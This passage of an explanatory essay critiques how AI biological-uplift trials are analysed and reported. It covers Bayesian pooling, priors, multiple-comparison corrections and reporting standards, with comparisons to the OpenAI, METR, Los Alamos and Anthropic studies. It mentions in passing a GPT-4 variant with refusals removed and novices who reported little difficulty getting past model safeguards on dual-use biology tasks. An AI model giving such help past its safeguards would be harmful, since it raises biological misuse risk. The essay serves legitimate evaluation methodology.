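A much simpler calculation shows how to get a pooled estimate. It takes the logarithm of each task's ratio and averages the three, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that more precise results count for more. For a log odds ratio, the variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which are the successes and failures in each arm. Cell culture had 53 successes and 24 failures in the AI arm and 42 and 34 in the control arm, so its variance is 1/53 + 1/24 + 1/42 + 1/34 ≈ 0.114. This calculation ignores that the same people did all three tasks.

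| Core task | Odds ratio | Weight | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 47% | 1.25 | 81% |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 28% | 0.85 | 10% |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 25% | 1.54 | 9% |
| Pooled (95% interval) | 1.40 (0.89 to 2.20) | | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.53) | |

The pooled risk ratio and the pooled odds ratio weight the tasks very differently. Risk ratios are much more precise when success is common, so cell culture gets four fifths of the weight in the pooled risk ratio, and the pooled value of 1.22 mostly reflects the cell culture result. In the pooled odds ratio, cloning and virus production together get more than half the weight. A reader who sees only "pooled across the core tasks" would probably assume that the tasks are weighted equally, which is not true of either ratio.

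With a flat prior, the pooled odds ratio corresponds to a 93% probability of benefit. Adding micropipetting and RNA quantification in the same way leaves the estimate at 1.40, narrows the interval to 0.97–2.03 and raises the probability to 96%. Both probabilities are too high because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others. The correlation between cell culture and virus production is about 0.3 in each arm. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 for every pair of core tasks widens their pooled interval from 0.89–2.20 to 0.80–2.48 and lowers the probability from 93% to 88%. The skill term in the team's model accounts for this correlation, which is a good reason to prefer that model to simple pooling.

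### From 36% to 78%

If we use only the primary endpoint and start with a flat prior for each arm's completion rate, the probability of benefit is about 36%, so benefit is less likely than not. If the team's 77.8% also refers to finishing all three tasks, the whole rise from 36% comes from borrowing information from other outcomes, mainly the AI arm's lead in cell culture and virus production. Micropipetting and RNA quantification contribute too, though neither is a core task.

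Borrowing is reasonable here because the same people, in the same laboratory and with the same AI systems, produced hundreds of other results, and there were only nine finishers. If AI helps about equally with every task, the other tasks give a better estimate of its effect on finishing than the finishers do.

However, Hong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that AI helps equally with every task. They report from the transcripts that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers for cloning, which was also one of the main bottlenecks. Partial pooling pulls the estimate for cloning up towards the estimates for tasks on which the AI arm did better. If mid-2025 models really were little help with cloning, this makes AI look more useful for finishing the sequence than it was.

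Virus production causes a smaller problem. Participants could try it only after succeeding at cell culture, but the published description of the model mentions no term for this requirement. If the model has no such term, it counts people who never got to try virus production as having failed at it. Part of the AI arm's lead in cell culture is then counted twice, the second time as a lead in virus production.

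### Five tasks say little about how much tasks differ

The spread τ determines how far partial pooling moves an estimate. If a task's log odds ratio has variance v, the task's own data contribute a share of τ² ÷ (τ² + v) to its estimate. With τ = 0.3, the share for cloning is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.186), or about a third, and the other two thirds come from the centre of the bell curve.

This table repeats the hand calculation for the core tasks under three assumed values of τ. The last two columns are for a new task drawn from the same bell curve. As before, the calculation ignores correlation between tasks.

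| Assumed spread τ | Odds ratio for cloning after pooling | Odds ratio for a new task (95% interval) | Probability of benefit for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical effects) | 1.40 | 1.40 (0.89 to 2.20) | 93% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.38 (0.61 to 3.12) | 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.36 (0.32 to 5.70) | 66% |

The central estimate hardly moves, but the probability of benefit for a new task falls from 93% to 66%. We can't tell from the core tasks which row is right, because their results fit identical effects only about 1.5 times as well as they fit a spread of 0.6. Adding two more tasks helps a little. With so few tasks, the posterior depends heavily on the prior for τ, and even a prior that looks harmless can determine how wide the final interval is. Hong and colleagues call their priors weakly informative but don't give the distributions in the paper. They compared four models and found similar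 pooled estimates but different estimates for the individual tasks. This is a useful check on the structure of the model, but it doesn't show how sensitive the results are to the prior for τ.

Drug developers meet the same problem when they use old trials to predict a new one. Training material from Novartis gives an example with eight earlier studies, in which 513 patients had received a placebo. If every study had the same underlying response rate, data from 513 patients would estimate it to within about four percentage points. But the model lets the rate differ between studies, and its 95% interval for a new study runs from 11% to 47%. The prior in the example carries about as much information as data from 43 patients. Novartis had eight studies of the same thing, but the Active Site trial had only five tasks, and they were quite different from one another.

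The team also chose the five tasks to represent one workflow, rather than sampling laboratory work at random, so "typical" means typical of an imagined population of tasks like these. A risk ratio for a typical task depends partly on the difficulty the model predicts for that task. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.45 if 7% of people would succeed without AI, but only 1.18 if 55% would.

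### Does cross-validation favour pooling?

The team chose among its four models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each outcome if it had been fitted to all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Score | Average probability given to the actual outcome |
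|---|---|---|
| With participant skill, tasks pooled | −309.0 | 66.8% |
| With participant skill, tasks separate | −310.8 | 66.6% |
| Without participant skill, tasks pooled | −362.7 | 62.2% |
| Without participant skill, tasks separate | −364.9 | 62.1% |

The last column converts the published scores into a geometric mean over 765 outcomes. Including skill improves the score by more than 50 points, which is strong evidence that people differed in ability. Pooling improves it by about two points, which is close to a tie. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model, which is still reasonable because it steadies the estimates for tasks with few successes. But a report should not say that cross-validation showed the tasks were similar enough to pool.

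The method also tests a different kind of prediction from the one in the headline, because it leaves out a single outcome but still fits the model to other people's results on the same task. To test predictions for a new task, the team would have to leave out a whole task, fit the model to the other four and check how well it predicted the fifth. With only five tasks, this test would be crude but more relevant.

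### What the reader believed beforehand

The prior for the effect of AI itself can matter as much as the prior for τ. We can see this by applying four different priors to the hand-pooled odds ratio of 1.40, with the allowance for correlation. One prior is flat, and each of the other three puts 95% of its probability within a factor of two of its centre.

| Prior | Odds ratio afterwards (95% credible interval) | Probability of benefit |
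|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.40 (0.80 to 2.48) | 88% |
| Sceptical, centred on 1 | 1.22 (0.79 to 1.90) | 82% |
| Optimistic, centred on 2 | 1.62 (1.04 to 2.51) | 98% |
| Pessimistic, centred on 0.5 | 0.93 (0.60 to 1.44) | 37% |

The optimistic prior is plausible, since the median forecasts for the trial imply an odds ratio of about 2.7. Someone who believed those forecasts could end up almost certain that AI helped, mostly because they were fairly certain before seeing the data. The pessimistic prior is more of a stress test, because few people expected AI to halve the odds. It shows that the data are too weak to persuade a reader who starts from a very different view. When a conclusion depends this much on the prior, readers need to see the results under several priors.

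### Why 85% is weak evidence

With a flat prior and a reasonably large sample, the probability of benefit is close to one minus the one-sided P value. For the primary endpoint, the z-test gives a one-sided P of about 0.64, and the flat-prior probability of benefit is 36%. For cell culture, the one-sided P of about 0.04 corresponds to a probability of benefit of about 96%.

On this scale, 85.5% corresponds roughly to a one-sided P value of 0.145, or 0.29 with a two-sided test. The 77.8% for the core tasks corresponds roughly to a one-sided P value of 0.22. These conversions are rough because the team's prior was not flat and its model was more complicated. They still help with calibration, because "an 85% chance that AI helps" sounds like a reason to act, but few researchers would get excited about P = 0.29. If AI made no difference, about one trial in seven would give a probability of benefit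 this high by luck. In the Novartis example, the new treatment counts as successful only if its probability of benefit is above 95%.

A probability of benefit also leaves out the possibility that AI makes practically no difference. A smooth prior gives an effect of exactly zero zero probability, so the posterior splits all the probability between benefit and harm. If a flat prior leads to a bell-shaped posterior with 85.5% of its probability on benefit, the data fit the best-supported gain less than twice as well as they fit no effect. Someone who began with even odds between that gain and no effect would still give no effect a probability of more than a third.

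The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the benefit. A huge trial that found a risk ratio of 1.02 (0.98 to 1.06) and a tiny one that found 3 (0.39 to 23) would both give about an 85% probability of benefit. Yet the gain in the huge trial would be too small to matter, and the tiny trial's result would be compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit. The probability that the gain exceeds some size that matters is more useful. The following figures are approximations from the published intervals, assuming that each posterior is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. This assumption reproduces the published probabilities of benefit to within a percentage point.

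| AI multiplies the success rate by more than | Core tasks | "Typical" task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (published) | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| 1.25 | 52% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |

If the model is right, a gain of at least 25% on the core tasks is about as likely as not, and a doubling is unlikely but possible. The team's ordinal models for procedural steps also gave probabilities of benefit, which should likewise be reported as conditional on those models.

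### What does an upper limit of 2.62 exclude?

Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift on a task is "likely modest", because the credible interval for a typical task excludes ratios above about 2.6. This is probably the most useful thing the model adds, but it is easy to read too much into it.

The confidence interval for the primary endpoint also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence and doesn't corroborate the credible interval's limit. The confidence interval is for finishing all three tasks and uses only the nine finishers, while the credible interval is for a single hypothetical task and uses all five real ones.

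For some tasks, the limit of 2.62 rules out nothing because the ratio could not have been that high. Over half the control arm succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. A ratio of 2.62 is possible only if fewer than about 38% of people succeed without AI. For a task with a 7% success rate without AI, it would mean a rise to about 18%, which some people would not call modest.

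A limit on AI's effect on one task doesn't limit its effect on a sequence of tasks. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. In the real trial, successes clustered in the same people, so the gain would compound less. Still, anyone interested in the whole sequence should use the interval for the core tasks, once it is clear what that interval describes. Even without the Bayesian model, the primary endpoint excludes the fivefold uplift in the scenario that Parry and colleagues put to forecasters.

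### How the practice fared in medicine

Doctors have argued over a similar case, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of 424 patients with septic shock, a life-threatening failure of the circulation caused by infection. The trial ran in five Latin American countries from March 2017 to March 2018, according to a secondary analysis, *Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation*. Doctors guided treatment in one group by capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to the skin after it is pressed) and in the other by the level of lactate in the blood. Bayesian Spectacles' *David Spiegelhalter’s Gullible Skeptic, and a Bayesian “Hard-Nosed Skeptic” Reanalysis* reports that after 28 days, 74 of 212 patients in the refill group had died (34.9%), compared with 92 of 212 in the lactate group (43.4%). The P value was 0.06, so by the usual convention the trial had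 not shown a difference.

Zampieri, Damiani and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the trial in *Effects of a Resuscitation Strategy Targeting Peripheral Perfusion Status*, using four priors that ranged from optimistic to pessimistic. The probability that the refill strategy lowered 28-day mortality was above 90% under all four. Yarnell, Granton and Tomlinson commended the study in an accompanying editorial and noted how consistent the result was across priors.

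The reanalysis was a much stronger case than the Active Site model. It concerned the trial's own primary outcome, with 166 deaths, and its estimate was favourable without borrowing from other outcomes. Its conclusion also held under a pessimistic prior. Even so, Zampieri and colleagues wrote only that the strategy "may result in lower mortality". That caution was right, because the counts are at most about five times as likely under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. A reader who began with even odds between the two would still put the chance of no effect at about one in six.

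*Management of sepsis and septic shock in the emergency department*, a later review, dropped this caution and said that several post-hoc analyses had "confirmed" the lower mortality. Reanalysing a trial can show that its result doesn't depend on one statistical method or prior, but it can't confirm the result, because the patients are the same and so is any chance imbalance between the groups. Later papers could easily make the same mistake with the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, citing a post-hoc ratio with a wide interval as a finding that AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful.

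The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK researchers later ran a larger trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2. *Statistical analysis plan for hemodynamic phenotype-based, capillary refill time-targeted resuscitation* (Orozco, García-Gallardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the planned analysis of 1,500 patients in 81 intensive care units on four continents. The researchers assumed that mortality would fall from 39% to 33%, a smaller drop than the 8.5 points in the original trial. They fixed the analysis before locking the data.

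But the new trial tests a more elaborate version of the refill strategy, and compares it with standard care instead of lactate-guided treatment. The primary outcome is a "win ratio", for which the researchers compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other. A patient who survives beats one who dies. If both survive, the one who comes off life support sooner wins, and if they still tie, the one who leaves hospital sooner wins. If both die, the pair is a tie. The plan gives 88% power for this outcome, but the same assumptions give only about 68% for mortality alone, by a standard approximation.

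A win ratio has the same weakness as a ladder of procedural steps, because a treatment can come out ahead by shortening time on life support without saving any lives. A favourable win ratio would therefore not be enough to confirm the reanalysis, which was about deaths. Readers would need the separate mortality result, and would still have to allow for the different comparison group.

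## How have other trials of AI assistance reported uncertain results?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous requests, while the students had the standard one. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of planning a biological attack. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

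With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on average and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant, but noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

### One question or fifty tests?

OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the arms, using five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) for each of five tasks, with experts and students analysed separately. It then applied a Bonferroni correction. If it corrected for all 50 comparisons, a P value had to be below 0.001 instead of 0.05 to be significant. By a standard approximation, a trial with 25 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% level, but at the 0.1% level the difference would have to be about 1.1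 standard deviations.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied that the trial had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. He is right that the correction suits a different purpose, which is to find out at which stage GPT-4 helped without being misled by a false alarm at any of them. To find out whether GPT-4 helped at all, researchers can average each person's scores and run a single test. OpenAI also wanted the trial to serve as a "tripwire" and wrote that missing a real risk could be far worse than a false alarm, but a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by accepting more misses.

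Still, the footnote is weaker evidence than an ordinary significant result. OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy as its primary endpoint in advance, and total completeness would also have been a reasonable choice. It is also unclear whether the footnote refers to the experts, the students or everyone. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", but the footnote claims this only for total accuracy. Registering a primary endpoint would have prevented most of this argument.

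Some of Marcus's other evidence is weak too. On all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the GPT-4 arm will lead on all five by chance about one time in ten. Marcus also highlighted one task on which four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and one of 25 did without it. He described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33.

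### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI concluded in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. A non-significant test cannot establish the upper limit that "at most" implies. Readers can work out a rough limit from the footnote. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was only just significant on its own, its 95% interval would extend to about 1.9 points out of 10. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had no margin for judging whether 1.9 points is mild.

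According to Marcus, Bloomberg then reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. By then, a claim about scores on written answers had become a claim about danger. Later in its discussion, OpenAI wrote that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", which fits the data better.

According to Walsh, the RAND Corporation reached an even more reassuring conclusion that month from a study of 15 teams of three people: language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the teams had only written plans. RAND had also added a team with extensive experience with language models, and its average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. When teams differ that much, a study of 15 can easily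 miss an effect of AI access.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided the floor effect by measuring time instead of success. METR ran the trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks, then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

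The trial needed only 16 developers because almost every task gave a usable time and each developer worked both with and without AI. But the estimate may not apply to other developers, however many tasks these 16 complete. The result also depends on an adjustment for task difficulty. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer. These tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers made before the coin flip, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The adjustment is sound because it uses only information from before randomisation, and Becker and colleagues report that other methods gave a similar slowdown. But the interval's lower limit is only 2%, so a small error could be enough to make it include zero.

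The estimate from an earlier trial at Google was in the opposite direction. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, "although our confidence interval is large". Becker and colleagues cite the 21% without that warning.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, were:

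| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR was more worried about which tasks and developers were missing. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

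Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for 30 of her 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70, saving her 15% of her time overall. If she keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, it will find no saving. Recruiting thousands of developers like her would narrow the interval around that estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". METR said it based the first conclusion largely on conversations with participants, but the published intervals also give it some support. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of about 31%. If we treat the two trials as independent, which is only roughly true, the 95% interval for that drop is about 5% to 50%.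 Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change, even though the later result by itself is compatible with no effect. Differences in who took part and which tasks they submitted could still explain part of it.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, because the trial is missing the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most. Other problems bias the estimates in a less predictable direction. For example, some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

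*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, explored how large the selection problem might be. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour high values, estimated a 20% speedup, and warned readers not to treat this as a best guess.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey that asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. METR called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Self-reports were wrong in the first trial, where developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time they took by 20%, although it had increased that time by 19%.

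### What the trials did with partial measures

Becker and colleagues kept their primary result and used screen recordings to help explain it. They labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of recordings, and found that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting the AI system, waiting for it and checking its output. They then examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They called this analysis "speculative", because the trial was too small to test so many explanations.

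In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the main result itself is harder to identify. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more. The paper allows at least three comparisons, for which the intervals and P values below are calculated from the counts:

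| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only | Difference (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points (−16 to +73) | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points (−31 to +60) | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points (−32 to +60) | 0.50 |

The last row probably matters most, because the team's methods define confirmation as the successful outcome. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses only the first-attempt counts, which favour AI most, but it does say that the trial was too small for firm conclusions and calls the direction "suggestive". The paper's text says that one more person in the internet group finished at the second attempt, but its table shows two, which is the number needed to reach the stated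 total of three.

Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the counts show what people achieved with some expert help, which may have hidden a difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues chose detailed description over formal hypothesis testing, and some of what they observed would not appear in any success rate. For example, participants complained that ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down. In earlier sessions, a version with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

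For future trials, they recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone can attempt, even after failing the one before. On the second day of their own trial, three of five people in the ChatGPT group succeeded and one of four in the internet group, whose fifth member had already failed and could not take part. If everyone started each segment with suitable materials, researchers could compare the full randomised groups every time. The results would describe separate skills, so the trial would still need another test of whether people could do the whole procedure.

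OpenAI's accuracy score had a similar problem. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. OpenAI reasoned that a basic mistake would make the later steps fail in practice. But Walsh points out that someone who got everything right except the first step could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. He suggests studying which steps people missed, and why.

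Developers' own trials often rely on graded plans as well. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists that compared plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a gain of 0.27, but the graders judged no plan in either group fully viable. This does not rule out full success with AI. Even if all 33 people had used AI, the true success rate could have been as high as about 9% (one-sided 95% limit), and the limit is higher for a smaller AI group.

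Walsh notes that a company testing its own models will always be suspected of a conflict of interest, although outside researchers may not have access to unreleased models. Publishing individual participants' scores would at least let outsiders check the analysis.

### Why knowledge tasks give clearer results

The clearest benefit in any of these trials was on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. They report that people with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Even at the lower limit of the interval, accuracy would have risen to about 12%, still a large gain.

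The design was less rigorous than those figures suggest. Only the 47 participants who did the long coding tasks were randomly assigned to a condition. The other ten answered the six sets of shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating removes most differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. But participants could predict which condition came next, and they chose their tasks from a shared list under a rule that favoured the sets with the fewest completed tasks. Ten people is also a small sample to generalise from, even if they answer many questions.

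Several features of knowledge tasks make an effect easier to detect:

- The ten people worked on about 200 questions, most of which two of them answered. In the Active Site trial, each person contributed one pass or fail to the primary endpoint over eight weeks. If each participant supplied only one such result, detecting a rise from 5% to 17% with 90% power would take about 110 people per arm.
- A wrong answer to one question does not stop anyone from attempting the next, whereas a failed culture can hold up everything that depends on it.
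- The model's answer can be the participant's answer. About 80% of participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, and on most of the question sets the best model working alone beat the novices who were using AI. Nobody can paste a model's answer into a test tube.

The partial measures also agreed with the main result. On three sets of questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues counted how many changes it would take to correct each participant's answer. People with AI needed fewer changes at every checkpoint. The checkpoints are not separate confirmations, but here they support a large difference in accuracy rather than substitute for one.

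The exception was a long virology exercise that 15 people attempted. The average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues call these scores "statistically similar", although a sample of 15 is too small to show that. They suggest that AI made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. That explanation is plausible but untested.

This trial and Active Site's differed in their participants, tasks and outcomes, so the gap between their results does not measure the importance of manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette*, another post from the University of Virginia, describes the cognitive barriers as falling faster than the physical ones, which comes close to saying that AI has solved the knowledge problem and left the manual one. But many people in the Active Site trial who failed at cloning had used the wrong materials or method,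 which is at least partly a problem of knowledge. Hong and colleagues sensibly warn that results on knowledge tests may overestimate the effect on laboratory work.

### How the conclusions changed in the retelling

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of mostly free-text responses, so it includes anyone who did not mention the subject. The paper's abstract states that these participants "reported little difficulty", while *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) states that they "reported no difficulty". The post also describes Active Site's pooled ratio of about 1.4 as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", although the ratio is for success on a hypothetical typical task.

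The table sets the trials' main results beside their conclusions. The interval for the Los Alamos pilot is calculated from its published counts.

| Trial | Design | Main estimate (95% interval) | Partial measures | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students, randomised | Accuracy +0.88 points out of 10 for experts, +0.25 for students; not significant after correction | Scores for five stages | "at most a mild uplift" |
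| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 developers, 246 randomised tasks | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | Screen recordings, used to suggest explanations | AI tools "slow down experienced open-source developers" in this setting |
| METR, 2026 | 57 developers, over 800 randomised tasks | Returning developers: 18% less time (38% less to 9% more); new developers: 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | None in the main estimate | "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speedup |
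| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices, randomised | Finished within two attempts: +20 points (−31 to +60) | Daily passes and observers' notes | "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring" |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices, 47 of them randomised | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Closeness to the right answer at each checkpoint | AI models "substantially uplift novices" |
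| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists, with AI or only the internet | Average score 0.64 against 0.37 | The score itself measures partial success | Higher scores with AI, but no fully viable plan |

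## How should the three kinds of evidence be combined in one report?

A report on a trial like Active Site's has to present no clear difference on the primary endpoint, partial results that mostly favour AI, and a model suggesting that a benefit is fairly likely. Researchers disagree about which of these should determine the conclusion. Some would base the conclusion on the primary endpoint, while others would make a Bayesian model the main analysis. The team at Los Alamos doubts that uplift trials should test hypotheses at all.

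### What reporting standards cover

CONSORT 2025 is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial in medicine should contain, and Hong and colleagues state that their trial satisfies it. Following it makes an unplanned analysis harder to hide, but a team can satisfy every item and still have to choose which result to put in the headline.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmark tests and give only preliminary advice on uplift trials. They ask researchers to be clear about what a trial had the power to show, and refer them to CONSORT and similar medical guidance. Two of STREAM's 28 criteria would suit uplift trials well. The first is that developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and when they set those thresholds. The second is that they state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, especially towards a higher risk,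 and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Using a third party helps if the details are too sensitive to publish.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a single primary outcome, or a composite whose weights the researchers justify and register in advance. It also advises researchers to check for floor effects in a pilot, and not to look for new outcome measures after the original ones show no effect. If they have to change a measure during the study, they should report the results under both versions. The guidelines are still a proposal, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

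### Letting the primary endpoint decide

The best argument for a strict hierarchy is that the primary endpoint is the only result the researchers could not choose after seeing the data. In the Active Site trial, it is also the closest measure of whether novices can complete the whole sequence, which is what people want to know. If a favourable step count can override it, naming a primary endpoint in advance achieves little.

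A strict hierarchy usually involves gatekeeping. The team puts its endpoints in order, tests them one at a time at the 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. If AI has no effect on any endpoint, the team can make a false claim only if the first test gives a false positive. The overall risk of a false claim therefore stays at 5%, however many endpoints there are.

Under this gate, formal testing in the Active Site trial would have stopped at the primary outcome, where P was 0.759. The team could still have reported the cell culture result with its interval, but could not have claimed a confirmed effect, even if that result's P value had been 0.001. A team can reduce this loss from a floor effect by splitting the 5% significance level, with 2.5% for completion and 2.5% for progress through the steps, so that either result can support a claim. With an odds ratio of 2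 and 153 people spread evenly over six levels, the split would lower the power of the progress test from about 79% to 68%.

The 2026 guidelines would also require P below 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI. The reasoning is that early studies set precedents and researchers in a new field have many ways to analyse their data. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. No estimate of AI's effect on performance in the Active Site trial meets the 0.005 threshold. The smallest P value is 0.012, from a log-rank test of how soon people succeeded at cell culture.

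In uplift trials, the stricter threshold would nearly double the sample needed to detect a doubling of the completion rate, from about 350 people per arm to about 680. Like OpenAI's Bonferroni correction, it also makes missing a real effect more likely, so it is poorly suited to testing for a possible hazard. The guidelines partly address this by suggesting equivalence tests for researchers who expect little or no effect. They also recommend treating P values as continuous evidence and labelling results "suggestive" or "strong", which is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold.

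### Should the four secondary endpoints be adjusted?

The Active Site trial had four secondary endpoints: success at cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125.

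The cell culture result (P = 0.059) misses both the ordinary and the corrected threshold. In the per-protocol set, Hong and colleagues describe cell culture success as "significantly higher" with AI (P = 0.025), but the difference would not be significant after the correction.

The Bonferroni correction is too conservative mainly when outcomes overlap, yet the team considered an adjustment too conservative because each task reflects a distinct skill. If the four skills were distinct and the results independent, testing each at 0.0125 would give an overall false-alarm risk of 1 − 0.9875⁴, or 4.9%, close to the intended 5%. The outcomes do overlap somewhat, but not enough to make a correction unnecessary. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, the uncorrected risk would still be about 16%.

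The argument also relies on the tasks being distinct, whereas the team's pooled model borrows information between tasks on the assumption that AI's effects on them are related. Both can be true, because AI can have similar effects on distinct skills, but the team should explain why both assumptions are reasonable.

A reader interested only in cell culture still needs an uncorrected interval for that task. A report could therefore give uncorrected 95% intervals for all four tasks, and add the corrected P value whenever it highlights a single task. For cell culture, the corrected P value is 4 × 0.059, or about 0.24.

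### Making a Bayesian model the main analysis

A team could instead register a Bayesian model as its main analysis. In a trial like Active Site's, where the primary endpoint uses one pass or fail per person, the model could use all 765 task outcomes and estimate the probability that AI's effect exceeds a stated size. Partial pooling would pull the most extreme task result toward the others, which partly corrects for multiple comparisons. Registering the model beforehand would also prevent the objection that the team turned to it because the planned tests were disappointing.

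The team would need a decision rule as well as a model. For example, it could claim a benefit if the probability that AI helps is above 95%, and claim to have ruled out a doubling if the probability of a doubling is below 5%. Anything else would be inconclusive. The Active Site model gives a 77.8% probability of benefit on the core tasks, and its published interval implies about a 7% probability of a doubling, so the result would be inconclusive on both questions. Nobody registered this rule, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that a Bayesian main analysis need not be more favourable to AI than a conventional one.

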